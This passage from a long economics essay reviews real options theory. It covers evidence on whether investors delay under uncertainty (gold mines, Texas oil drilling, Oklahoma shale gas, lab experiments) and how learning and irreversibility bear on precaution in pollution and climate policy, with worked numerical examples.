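The calculation with borrowed widgets requires a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves with theirs. Pindyck thinks such a market exists for most commodities and many manufactured goods, but perhaps not for a new product unlike any existing one. Without one, the investor can still calculate a threshold by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck warns that no theory determines the correct rate. For a project with 20 percent volatility and no expected growth, a discount rate of 2 percent gives a threshold of 2.6 times the cost, while a rate of 12 percent gives 1.5 times. McDonald and Siegel admit that a government cannot sell a claim on the future benefits of a canal through the Everglades, so the V in their formula is only the analysts' best guess in that case.

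Volatility is just as hard to estimate. Traders can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but an unbuilt canal has no price history. Pindyck describes 20 and 30 percent as conservative figures for many projects, yet going from 20 to 30 percent raises the threshold from 2 to 2.8 times the cost. The formula also assumes that news arrives steadily and in small changes. If most of what the investor hopes to learn will come from one study or court ruling, a two-period calculation like the one for the widget factory is a better guide.

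Adner and Levinthal raised a different objection in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). They argued that an investment works like an option only if the firm will later make a credible decision about whether to stop. A share option has an expiry date and a market price, so its owner can see when it is worthless. But a manager whose new product fails can look for other customers, change the design or ask for another year. Since no single failure proves that the project is hopeless, the firm may keep funding it long after it should have stopped.

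Starting the two-stage factory is worth $250 if the firm will stop when the price falls, but loses $100 on average if the managers always finish what they start. The first stage is therefore worth paying for only if there is at least a 29 percent chance that they would stop. The objection applies less to a firm that is still waiting to start, because it has nothing to abandon.

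## Whether investors wait as the theory says

The threshold formula gives the point at which an investor should go ahead, but real investors may act sooner or later. Economists have tested this mostly on land, oil, gas and gold, because these have published market prices and records of when owners acted. The tests examine whether uncertainty delays investment, whether the delay is as long as the formula recommends, and whether managers knowingly use the real options method. These are separate questions, because firms might delay when uncertainty rises but by far too little, or delay by the right amount without having heard of real options.

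### What buyers pay for the right to wait

If waiting has value, vacant land should sell for more than it would be worth to someone who had to build on it immediately. *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models* (Quigg, 1993) found that this premium averaged 6 percent in Seattle land sales. The prices also implied that buyers of commercial property expected volatility of 18 to 28 percent a year, close to the 20 to 30 percent that Pindyck considers conservative for many projects.

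An average premium of 6 percent can be consistent with a formula under which investors should sometimes wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Land that is ready for building carries no premium, which lowers the average even if other plots carry large ones. Estimation error is a bigger problem than averaging. Quigg had to estimate the value of buildings that did not exist, and a systematic error of a few percent could create the premium or hide it.

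*The Real Option Premium in Japanese Land Prices* (Yamaguchi, Takezawa and colleagues, 2000) applied Quigg's model to Tokyo. The option to wait made up a slightly smaller share of land prices during the bubble of the late 1980s, which would make sense if owners were closer to building then.

Oil companies also pay for the right to wait when they buy offshore leases, which let them explore a tract of seabed and decide later whether to develop it. Paddock, Siegel and Smith (1988), in *Option Valuation of Claims on Real Assets*, showed how to value such a lease as an option. Methods designed for shares were not enough, so they added a model of the market for petroleum reserves. They then compared their values with companies' actual bids. Bids are weak evidence about waiting, though, because they don't show when a company will drill. A high bid may also reflect optimism instead of option value,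 since the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the lease was worth.

### Whether uncertainty delays action

Gold mines give more direct evidence. Closing and reopening a mine both cost money, so an owner who is unsure about future prices has a reason to leave the mine as it is. Greater price volatility should therefore make owners less likely to close an open mine or reopen a closed one.

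In *When are real options exercised* (1999, final version 2002), Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Between 1988 and 1993 the gold price fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. Moel and Tufano estimated how different conditions changed the chance that a mine would be open in a given year.

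| Conditions | Mine was open the year before | Mine was closed the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5 percent | 16.0 percent |
| Gold price $10 higher | 92.8 percent | 18.3 percent |
| Running costs one standard deviation higher | 84.1 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Gold price volatility one standard deviation higher | 94.0 percent | no clear effect |

Most open mines stay open anyway, and higher volatility raised the chance of staying open only from 91.5 to 94.0 percent, but this cut the chance of closing by almost a third, from 8.5 to 6.0 percent. For closed mines the estimate had the predicted sign but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data contained only ten reopenings for economic reasons, too few to settle the matter. *Uncertainty and investment*, a later study of oil rigs, calls the evidence from the mines mixed, which seems fair.

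Mines may also stay open for reasons that have nothing to do with option value. Moel and Tufano found that a firm was more likely to keep a mine open if its other mines had low costs. They suspect that managers dislike layoffs and can delay them longer when the rest of the firm is profitable. This complicates the test, because an economist can always make the model fit by counting this reluctance as another cost of closing. Moel and Tufano had no direct figures for closing costs. The two substitutes they tried, the cost of building the mine and whether it was underground, did not help explain which mines closed.

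Oil drilling provides a cleaner test because companies cannot recover its costs, and the prices of options on oil show how much volatility traders expect. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg 2014) compared this expected volatility with drilling in Texas and found that companies drilled less when it rose. Expected volatility explained drilling better than past price swings did, as it should if companies look ahead. The study used fields with a single operator, so no company had to worry about what its neighbors were doing. This makes the result easier to interpret, but such fields are less typical of the industry. The data also cover only Texas and end in 2003.

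Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017), in *Real Option Exercise*, found a similar response among companies drilling for shale gas in Oklahoma. When gas price volatility rose by one standard deviation, the hazard rate of drilling fell by 28.5 percent.

Copper mines are an exception. Slade (2018) estimated the price at which companies go ahead with a new mine, and found that greater uncertainty lowered it at many mines. A likely reason is that a mine takes years to build. A company that waits for a high copper price will have nothing to sell until long afterwards, whereas one that starts early can leave the mine unfinished or idle if the price turns out to be low. Waiting therefore means missing some of the high prices, and it gives less protection against low ones. The result contradicts the simple claim that uncertainty always causes delay, but not option theory in general, since Abel, Dixit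 and colleagues had shown that uncertainty can raise investment when a firm can back out later.

Nicholas Bloom's 2009 article "The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks" extended the question to the whole American economy. Bloom studied jumps in stock market volatility after events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Industrial production typically fell by about 1 percent within four months and then rebounded. Bloom reproduced this pattern with a model in which firms stop hiring and investing until the uncertainty passes, much as in Bernanke's account of recessions. But wars and terrorist attacks are also bad news in themselves. Bloom allowed for changes in share prices, but that can't fully separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a worse outlook. Kellogg's evidence is stronger on this point because the oil price and its expected volatility can move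 separately.

More studies of individual firms would help show whether investors wait. In a presentation on oil rigs, Elder (2024) still described firm-level evidence as limited, because few data sets link particular investments to the uncertainty the investor faced.

### Whether the delay is long enough

Kellogg found that when expected volatility changed, Texas companies adjusted their drilling by about the theoretically optimal amount, and that ignoring volatility would have cost them a significant amount of money. Décaire and colleagues found that gas companies drilled much too early. Both findings can be right, because a company may respond correctly to changes in volatility and still set its threshold for drilling too low at every level of volatility.

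The gas companies were unusually free to wait. Each already had one producing well on a square mile of land and could drill more wells there at any time while that well kept producing. Décaire and colleagues counted 819 such opportunities, of which companies had used 306 by 2015. Those companies could have waited about 20 years, but on average they waited less than two. They drilled when the net present value was $1.25 million, although keeping the option would have been worth $2.60 million. By this estimate they gave up 52 percent of the option's value, though the loss ranges from 32.5 to 76.2 percent under other reasonable assumptions.

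The accuracy of these figures depends on the benchmark, which assumes that the value of gas reserves moves at random, with no tendency to return to a normal level. If the companies expected high gas prices to fall back, drilling while prices were high was less of a mistake than it appears. Companies were also more likely to drill after a competitor had drilled next door, and the version that Décaire and colleagues published in 2020 gives such peer effects as much weight as volatility.

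Laboratory experiments avoid the uncertain benchmark, because the experimenters choose the odds and can calculate the best policy exactly. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave each subject an investment opportunity whose value moved up and down at random, with an upward trend. The subject could take the current value, minus a fixed cost, at any moment, but the opportunity could vanish without warning.

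The best policy was to invest when the value V first reached

V* = (1 + w*) × C,

where C is the cost and w* is the premium for giving up the option to wait. This is the threshold formula again, with w* equal to 1/(β − 1).

In the working paper *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people each played 80 rounds. Those who faced a low premium invested close to the optimal point on average. Those who faced a medium or high premium invested too early, although they waited longer when the premium was higher. By the last 20 rounds, their choices had moved close to the optimum. Even so, subjects reacted too little to differences in volatility and in the risk that the opportunity would vanish. In this respect they did worse than Kellogg's oil companies, which had real money at stake and years of experience.

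People understandably take a while to learn this. In the earlier example, where the best threshold is $200 million, investing at $150 million instead loses only 11 percent of the option's value on average. A loss of that size is hard to notice in any one attempt because luck also affects the result. An investor who consistently acts a little too early may therefore still be doing nearly as well as possible.

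### Whether managers use the method knowingly

The laboratory subjects approached the right answer by trial and error. Oprea and colleagues describe them as adjusting after each round, becoming more patient if they had invested too early and less patient if they had waited and lost the opportunity. When the researchers simulated this kind of learning, it settled close to the optimum. An oil company could develop good habits in the same way, so behavior that fits the formula does not show that anyone calculated it.

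Moel and Tufano argue that mine managers do more than compare benefits with costs. A manager who only recalculated net present value every year would have no reason to consider volatility, but when the researchers left volatility out of their model, its predictions were substantially worse. They concede that they cannot use their data to distinguish option pricing from other ways of planning under uncertainty, including some in which managers dislike risk.

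Smith and McCardle report in *Valuing Oil Properties* (1998) that the oil industry relies heavily on decision analysis, a formal method in which analysts lay out the possible choices and events as a tree, assign probabilities and work backwards to find the best plan. If one of the branches is "wait", the analysis values the option to wait. The two-period calculation for the widget factory is a small decision tree.

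Smith and McCardle doubt that most real projects have the matching securities that option pricing requires. An oil company can use futures to hedge against changes in the oil price, but no security pays out when a particular reservoir produces less than expected. They recommend option pricing for the risks that markets cover and decision analysis for the rest. So a company may deliberately put a value on flexibility without using the threshold formula.

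Companies may also use a cruder rule, such as investing only when the expected return reaches a fixed minimum. The gas companies in Oklahoma tended to drill once a well's expected return reached about 18 percent a year. Requiring a high return makes a company wait for something better than breaking even, without having to estimate an option value. A fixed minimum would not explain why the same companies drilled less when prices became more volatile, so they must also have accounted for uncertainty in some other way. Drilling records don't show how the companies made their decisions.

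### Decisions without precedents

All of this evidence comes from choices that people make many times or that closely resemble other choices, which is what makes the studies possible. Nobody can tell from one well's result whether it was drilled too early, because the result also depends on luck. Across hundreds of wells, luck largely averages out and a pattern becomes visible. A government that decides once whether to build a canal through the Everglades produces only one outcome, which isn't enough to judge whether it waited for the right length of time.

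Researchers also need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's opinion. Kellogg could take one from the oil options market, and Oprea and colleagues could set the level of uncertainty themselves. But no market prices the uncertainty about what biologists might discover in an undeveloped valley. Without agreed odds, there is no correct threshold to compare the decision with, and a critic who thinks the planner acted too soon may have assumed different odds.

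Practice also matters. The laboratory subjects improved over dozens of rounds in which mistakes cost little, and oil companies drill many wells. Someone with only one decision to make is more like a subject in the first round, so they may act too early. But that is a guess from a game with small stakes, and a legislature that spends years on hearings and studies might instead wait too long. After all, mine owners left mines closed even after the price of gold had recovered.

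## When the prospect of learning does not call for more caution

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a planner either develops land or preserves it, and development affects the future only by ruling out preservation. Under those conditions, expecting to learn more can only favor waiting. But many irreversible decisions involve choosing how much to do, and they also change the value of later choices. In those cases, the prospect of learning can be a reason to take more of the irreversible action.

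Suppose a widget maker must order its machines now and will hire workers next year. It can't resell the machines or order more later. Widgets will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Output is proportional to the fourth root of the number of machines times the square root of the number of workers. If the firm has to hire before it learns the price, it will hire as many workers as it would if the price were certain to be $100, the average. If it learns the price first, it will hire nine times as many workers at the high price as at the low one. Any given number of machines then earns 25 percent more on average after wages, and the firm should order 56 percent more machines than if it had to hire before learning the price.

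Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, analyzed a firm of this kind. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, confirm that the prospect of better information increases its investment when output follows a formula like this one, even though the machines are a sunk cost and the firm does not mind risk. Unlike Pindyck's factory owner, this firm can't postpone the whole investment until the news arrives, and its machines are more useful if it knows how hard to run them.

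### Epstein's condition

Epstein found a test for which way learning pushes today's action. Let a be the size of that action and b the later choice. The unknown is θ, as before, and p is what the decision-maker believes about θ when choosing b. If U(a, b, θ) is the total payoff, the best that the decision-maker can expect with beliefs p is

J(a, p) = max over b of E[U(a, b, θ)],

where p supplies the probabilities. Write Jₐ(a, p) for the marginal value of a, which is how much J changes when a is slightly larger. Epstein's condition has three parts:

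- If Jₐ is concave in p, better information lowers today's action or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ is convex in p, better information raises it or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ is neither, some improvements in information raise today's action and others lower it.

A function is concave if its graph lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, and convex if the graph lies on or below that line.

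The proof starts from the fact that planners cannot expect in advance to change their minds in a particular direction, so the average of the beliefs they might later hold equals their beliefs today. Better information makes those possible beliefs more extreme without changing their average. If the marginal value of today's action is a concave function of later beliefs, spreading out the beliefs cannot raise its average. That average was zero at the action that was best before, so it is now zero or negative, and the planner should do the same or less. If the function is convex, the planner should do the same or more.

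The reservoir example, in which a planner who expects to learn floods less land, shows the concave case. In the second period, the fiftieth square mile will be worth $40,000 if the higher estimate of the benefits is right and −$20,000 if the lower one is. Let p be the probability of the higher estimate. Having flooded that square mile early matters only if the planner later wishes it were dry, so its future value is

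min{0, $40,000p − $20,000(1 − p)}.

This is zero whenever p is at least one-third, and falls to −$20,000 as p falls to zero. It is therefore zero at even odds, but averages −$10,000 if the planner will learn the truth. The graph is concave because it bends at one-third, and it bends there because the planner cannot drain the land. Epstein proved the same result for a planner who paves farmland for highways and can never restore it.

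For the widget maker, the marginal value of a machine rises with the square of the expected price. This value is therefore convex in the firm's beliefs, so the firm orders more machines when it expects to learn more.

### A pollutant that accumulates

Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so emissions today restrict what later generations can do and make their emissions more harmful. Freixas and Laffont noticed in 1984 that the irreversibility effect can reverse when today's decision directly affects later welfare, according to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000).

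Suppose the first unit emitted in each of two periods is worth $100, and each further unit is worth $1 less. All emissions stay in the air and do their damage in the second period. The damage from one more unit is then the number of units in the air multiplied by either 50 cents or $1.50, with equal probability. A planner who expects to learn nothing emits 33 units in each period. One who will learn the damage rate before the second period emits 36 units in the first, then 55 if the rate is low or 18 if it is high.

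The informed planner emits more now because society will cut back sharply if the news is bad, leaving less pollution for today's emissions to add to. At 33 units, the expected damage from emitting one more unit today is about $62 when information is coming, compared with about $67 when it is not.

As long as the planner will want to emit something later, the marginal value of emitting now is convex in beliefs about the damage. But if the news could be so bad that the planner would want to remove pollution from the air and could not, the graph bends the other way, as it did for the reservoir, and the whole function is neither convex nor concave. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, and derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect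 holds. In this example, learning lowers emissions now if the planner would otherwise intend to emit nothing in the second period, because news can then only increase later emissions, which would make today's more harmful.

### Risk aversion and prudence

The planners in these examples care only about average outcomes. Dislike of risk adds two more effects, which Epstein illustrated with a person deciding how much to save. Spending is the irreversible choice. Suppose the person will later get better information about the return on savings. That information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but the person can also spend more now because the information will make them better off on average in the future.

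Which force is stronger depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls by about γ percent. Epstein found that the prospect of information increases saving if γ is below 1, reduces it if γ is above 1 and has no effect if γ is 1.

Gollier and colleagues found the same dividing line for pollution. In their model, society uses a product today and again later. Part of today's use remains in the environment, and the total does damage at an unknown rate, which reduces later consumption. Their general result uses two measures of the utility function v, which gives the satisfaction from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. Prudence is P = −v‴/v″, and it measures how strongly people save against a riskier future. Better information leads to lower use today only if

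P ≥ 2A.

With constant relative risk aversion and consumption w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition requires γ to be at most 1.

Information has two opposing effects here too. It lets society adjust its later use to the damage rate, which raises average consumption and makes people worry less about the future. But society will also change its exposure in response to news, which makes future consumption harder to predict, and prudent people prepare by using less now. The second effect is stronger when the condition holds.

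In Gollier and colleagues' numerical example, society has an endowment of 100 in each period, plus what it gets from the product. Ninety percent of first-period use, c, remains in the environment. Each unit there later destroys either 0.8 or 1.15 units of consumption, with equal probability. Before the second period, a study will change the chance of high damage from 50 percent to either 70 or 30 percent.

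If society can remove the pollutant later, its best expected payoff in the second period is

(100 − 0.9c)^(1−γ) × k(p)/(1 − γ),

where k(p) depends only on what society then believes. Since society will choose the best response to each belief, k(p)/(1 − γ) is convex. When γ is below 1, k is therefore convex too. When γ is above 1, dividing by a negative number turns the curve over, and k is concave. The marginal future value of c is

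−0.9 × (100 − 0.9c)^(−γ) × k(p),

and the minus sign reverses the curvature again. By Epstein's condition, learning lowers first-period use when γ is below 1 and raises it when γ is above 1. With a γ of 0.5, the study raises the expected future cost of a little more use today by 7.6 percent. With a γ of 2, it reduces that cost by 4.2 percent.

The next table gives the best first-period use, calculated from these parameters.

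| Relative risk aversion | No study | Study, and society can remove the pollutant | Study, and society cannot remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Gollier and colleagues report 4 where the first row has 2.3, but their parameters produce 2.3. In every row, being unable to remove the pollutant makes society more cautious, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. When γ is 2, this added caution isn't enough to cancel the other effect, so the prospect of the study still raises first-period use from 2.9 to 3.1.

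So the argument for precaution depends on γ, and economists disagree about its value. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100, and note that γ would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. If γ is above 1, learning by itself favors more pollution now. A γ below 1 guarantees the opposite only for certain families of utility functions or simple kinds of risk. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues prove that learning can lower pollution now in one case and raise it in another. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that these competing effects give the option-value argument for precaution a "weak economic basis".

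### When the irreversibility effect does hold

One way to predict the effect of learning is to look at how the value of information changes with today's action. A planner's expected payoff with learning is the payoff without learning plus the value of the information. If that value shrinks as the action gets larger, the planner should do less than she would without learning. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* establishes that the irreversibility effect holds when information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility, and suggests that it holds more widely than economists generally recognize. In the reservoir example, information is worth less the more land is already flooded, so the prospect of learning is a reason to flood less. For the widget maker, each extra machine makes information about the price more valuable, so the prospect of learning is a reason to buy more.

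In 1984, Jones and Ostroy extended Epstein's condition to problems with abrupt changes in payoffs. They measured flexibility by how many new positions a decision-maker can reach at a given cost. They argued that learning favors flexible positions, and used this to explain why investors hold cash. Salanié and Treich interpret the mathematics almost the opposite way. They say learning favors actions that increase the loss from later mistakes, because a better-informed person makes fewer of them. For example, a firm with many machines loses more by hiring the wrong number of workers, but it won't make that mistake if it knows the price. They also show that in a simple version of the cash example, the cost of trading has no effect by itself. Cash is attractive because Jones and Ostroy limit how much of every other asset an investor can hold.

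Salanié and Treich set out exactly when learning has a predictable effect. The Arrow-Fisher result always holds if today's action and the later one contribute separately to the total payoff, and today's action matters later only by making some choices impossible. The result can fail if the action can be undone at a cost that rises gradually. In their version of the Arrow-Fisher forest, the prospect of learning may lead even a risk-neutral planner to cut more trees or fewer. The direction depends on the third derivatives of the adjustment costs, which describe how the slope of the marginal cost changes and which few planners could estimate. Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule," which seriously limits the irreversibility effect because most real decisions can be reversed at some cost.

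### How much learning matters in climate models

The prospect of learning has an ambiguous effect on caution, and most of the early climate models found that the effect was also tiny. *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000) used simplified versions of a climate and economic model from MIT. In the model, industrialized countries chose one limit on emissions growth for 2010 to 2019 and another for 2020 to 2100. Between the two decisions, they learned either nothing or exactly how sensitive the climate was, how quickly the ocean absorbed heat and carbon, and how much damage warming would do.

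Learning usually changed later policy. The countries had an 80 percent chance of finding that damages were lower than expected and emitting more, and a 14 percent chance of finding that damages were higher and emitting less. But the best policy for the first decade was to do nothing, whether or not they would learn later. The prospect of learning changed that first-decade policy only under extreme assumptions, such as an 85 percent chance of high climate sensitivity, an 85 percent chance of slow ocean uptake and a 95 to 97.5 percent chance of high damage costs.

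The countries could choose from only eight policies in the first decade, so a small effect of learning on their choice could have gone undetected. Webster therefore fitted equations to the model's costs and calculated the term through which learning affects the first decision. That term was 0.00738 with learning and 0.00739 without.

Webster's explanation is that emissions in the first decade barely changed the cost of emitting or cutting one more ton later. If they did not change it at all, Jₐ would be linear in beliefs, and learning could not affect policy in the first decade, however much it changed later policy. The models also left out some links between periods that might be strong, such as a shift in Atlantic Ocean currents. When Webster assumed that early limits on emissions would make later cuts much cheaper by encouraging better technology, the prospect of learning called for stricter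 limits now if expected damages were moderate and looser limits if they were high.

Other studies found effects in opposite directions. Webster reports that learning slightly increased early cuts in a 1994 model by William Nordhaus. In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph adapted another climate model and found that learning reduced early cuts for most parameter values. Gollier and colleagues suggest that many modelers found little effect partly because they assumed a γ of 1, the value at which the opposing forces cancel.

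Jensen and Traeger (2014), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty and Learning*, found that uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the best carbon tax today by about 25 percent. This figure measures the effect of uncertainty in a model where people also learn, not the effect of learning alone. A later version, *Structure, Shocks, and Speed*, separates two ways learning affects the tax. The expectation that uncertainty will shrink lowers it, while the possibility of being surprised by new evidence raises it. The paper also shows that similar-looking models of learning can give very different answers.

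Webster doubts that the dispute over whether to act now or wait for more research is about learning. People who want to act now usually expect severe climate damage and cheap emissions cuts, while those who want to wait expect the reverse. In the MIT model, these beliefs affect the choice of policy far more than the prospect of better information does.

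## When precaution is itself irreversible

Irreversibility can be a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions now or a reason to wait. The gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favors acting early. But a utility that scraps its coal plants can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Arrow and Fisher's planner faced only the risk of irreversible environmental damage, because leaving a valley wild requires no investment in equipment.

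Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the case for caution to situations where failing to act is the irreversible mistake. Suppose sewage feeds algae in a lake and the trout decline. If another species replaces them, the trout may not return even after the water is clean. A regulator who stops the pollution and then learns that the trout were never in danger can let it resume, but one who waits may be too late to save them. However, most of the cost of a treatment plant can't be recovered, because the plant will sell for very little if the lake turns out not to need it.

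### Protection now or protection later

Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real and would cause damage of 100 if it is. Protection bought now costs 30 and always works. Protection bought later costs 40, but by then the buyer will know whether the danger is real. Going without protection costs 50 on average, so a buyer who ignores the chance to learn pays 30 now. If late protection always works, waiting costs only 20 on average, because the buyer pays 40 half the time and nothing otherwise.

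Now suppose that late protection fails with probability f, in which case the buyer pays for it and suffers the damage anyway. Waiting then costs

½ × (40 + 100f) = 20 + 50f,

and early protection is better once f exceeds 0.2. (Above 0.6, late protection is no longer worth buying, and waiting simply costs 50.)

More generally, let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the damage, K₁ the cost of early protection and K₂ the cost of late protection. As long as late protection is worth buying, early protection is better if

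K₁ < p(K₂ + fD).

If the damage were 1,000 instead of 100, a failure rate of just over 2 percent for late protection would justify paying early. If the damage were 100 but the danger had only a one-in-ten chance of being real, the expected loss would be 10, so early protection would not be worth paying 30 for even if late protection never worked.

The comparison also depends on how much of the 30 is sunk. If the buyer could recover half of it after learning that there was no danger, early protection would cost 22.5 on average and would be better than waiting whenever f exceeded 0.05. If two-thirds were recoverable, early protection would be as good as waiting even if late protection never failed.

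### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the same conflict for pollutants that accumulate. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent and serious, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck (1998) reports in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that, in Kolstad's models, faster learning justifies lower emissions now if control costs are not sunk, but can justify either lower or higher emissions if they are partly sunk.

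*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example of the choice between acting now and waiting. A policy costs $2 billion, all of it sunk, and permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, society will learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal probability. The discount rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant decays each year.

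The policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion today, so its net present value is $500 million. Even so, it is better to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage is high. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in costs but adds $1.243 billion in damage, a net gain of $87 million. Each row below changes one thing in the example, except the fourth, which combines two changes. The third row is an extra case calculated from Pindyck's equations.

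| Case | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollutant decays at 1 percent a year | Act now | $162 million |
| Later damage is $10 or $36 a ton | Act now | $5 million |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton, and decay is 1 percent | Wait | $341 million |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |
| Society can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy | Act now | $98 million |

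Pindyck attributes the second result to the greater irreversibility of the damage. But slower decay also makes each ton do more harm in total, so the policy prevents $3 billion of damage instead of $2.5 billion. If the yearly damage per ton is a sixth lower, which keeps the total at $2.5 billion, waiting is again better by $87 million. In this model, permanence favors early action only by increasing the total damage, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts if it adds up the damage correctly.

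Sunk costs alone can affect whether it is better to act now or wait. If society could recover about three-quarters of the policy's cost on learning that the damage was low, acting now would be as good as waiting, even with nothing else about the policy or the pollutant changed.

The cases with damage of $0 or $40 illustrate what Pindyck calls a "good news principle", the counterpart of Bernanke's bad news principle. If the damage turns out to be high, society adopts the policy whether or not it waited. Waiting lets society avoid spending $2 billion if the problem turns out to be minor. Greater uncertainty makes the good outcome better and so increases the value of waiting.

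This holds only if the average damage stays the same. If only the worse outcome rises, from $30 to $36, acting now becomes slightly better, because society's emissions during the ten years will keep doing damage afterwards. When one person says uncertainty about a danger justifies waiting and another says it justifies haste, they may simply disagree about whether the uncertainty has raised the average damage.

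### One large step or several small ones

The choice also changes if society can act in stages. Pindyck considers a version in which the first ton of emissions costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently and each further ton costs 4 cents more than the last. If society can cut emissions only once, waiting is worth $303 million and cutting today is worth $235 million, so it should wait. If it can cut some now and more later, it should eliminate about 56,000 tons a year today and decide about the rest in ten years, a plan worth $344 million. The cheapest cuts are worth making now even if the damage may prove low, and only the expensive ones should wait.

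Political costs may rule this out. Pindyck argues that governments find it hard to adopt a major environmental policy and hard to change it afterwards, so they may have only one chance to choose. One compromise is a policy that expires. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it keeps more flexibility. In that model, the accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on the best policy. This fits the previous section's pollution example, where being unable to remove gases mattered only if society might later learn something bad enough to make it want to remove them.

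### Does uncertainty favor delay?

In Pindyck's 1998 paper (published in a journal in 2000), the yearly damage per ton keeps changing at random, so the uncertainty never ends, and society can adopt the policy at any time. With the same costs and emissions as before, the ordinary cost-benefit rule is to adopt the policy once the damage reaches $16 a ton. The threshold rises to $32 at a volatility of 20 percent and to about $60 at 40 percent. These are 2 and 3.7 times the ordinary threshold, the same multiples as for a firm whose project has a 4 percent payout rate. At $20 a ton, the policy passes the ordinary test, but society should still wait at either volatility.

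Pindyck's explanation is that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of lower emissions forever, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. This is reasonable if a little more pollution does only a little more harm. It would be a poor guide for the trout lake, where one more year of sewage could let another species take over.

The result is secure only for damage proportional to the amount of pollution, a case where *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* confirmed Pindyck's solution. Pindyck also solved the model for damage that rises with the square of the amount, which is probably more realistic, but the same note showed that this solution is wrong.

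Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They made the amount of pollutant uncertain instead of the damage per ton, and assumed that harm rises more than proportionally with the amount. They found no simple rule when the uncertainty is small, but found that society should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough. A likely reason is that an unexpectedly large amount of pollutant adds more harm than an unexpectedly small amount saves, so greater uncertainty raises the average harm. Their disagreement with Pindyck is therefore less about the value of waiting than about which quantity is uncertain.

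Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, also found that the buildup of pollution matters more than sunk investment. In their model a pollutant may trigger a catastrophe. If the pollutant decays more slowly, society should invest more in control equipment in the long run, but that investment should be the same whether or not the equipment can be turned back into consumer goods. But the model leaves out learning, so society never discovers that it has bought too much. Narain and Fisher accept that the main question about greenhouse gases is how soon and how strictly to control them, and a model of the long run does little to answer it.

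They also object to Kolstad's definition of sunk capital as equipment that wears out slowly, because a durable machine may be easy to convert to another use.

### Other ways that delay closes options

Some opportunities to act expire. In *Time is Running Out*, Chen, Funke and Glanemann added a deadline to a real options model of climate policy, because keeping warming below 2°C would require massive emissions cuts within a few years. The deadline can bring action forward, though high uncertainty about the climate still encourages delay. In the protection example, if each year of waiting adds 5 percentage points to the chance that late protection will fail, early protection is better whenever research will take more than four years to reveal the truth.

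Delay also loses some benefits permanently. A dam that opens a year late never generates that year's electricity, and a drug approved a year late does nothing for patients who died in the meantime. Such losses can be enormous, and they are central to the dispute over delaying advanced AI. But the ordinary comparison between acting now and waiting already includes them as losses from delay, like the widget that Pindyck's firm fails to sell in its first year. Adding a premium because they are irreversible would count them twice.

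Long construction times can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty, as Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996). Suppose a firm can start a plant today for 10 and finish it next year for 90. The market for its product will last three years, beginning next year. If the plant were certain to earn 32 a year, the firm should not build it, because it would earn 96 in total and cost 100.

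Now suppose the plant will earn either 62 or 2 a year, with equal probability, and the firm will find out which before it has to pay the 90. If it starts today, it will finish the plant and collect 186 in the good case, and abandon the site in the bad case. Its expected gain is 38. If it waits for the news before starting, it will miss the first of the three years, and its expected gain is only 12. The firm should therefore start at once, although the plant was not worth building without the uncertainty.

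If plants took no time to build, the firm would wait for the news, because it could still benefit from all three years and waiting would be worth 43. As with the two-stage factory, starting early is worthwhile only if the firm can stop partway.

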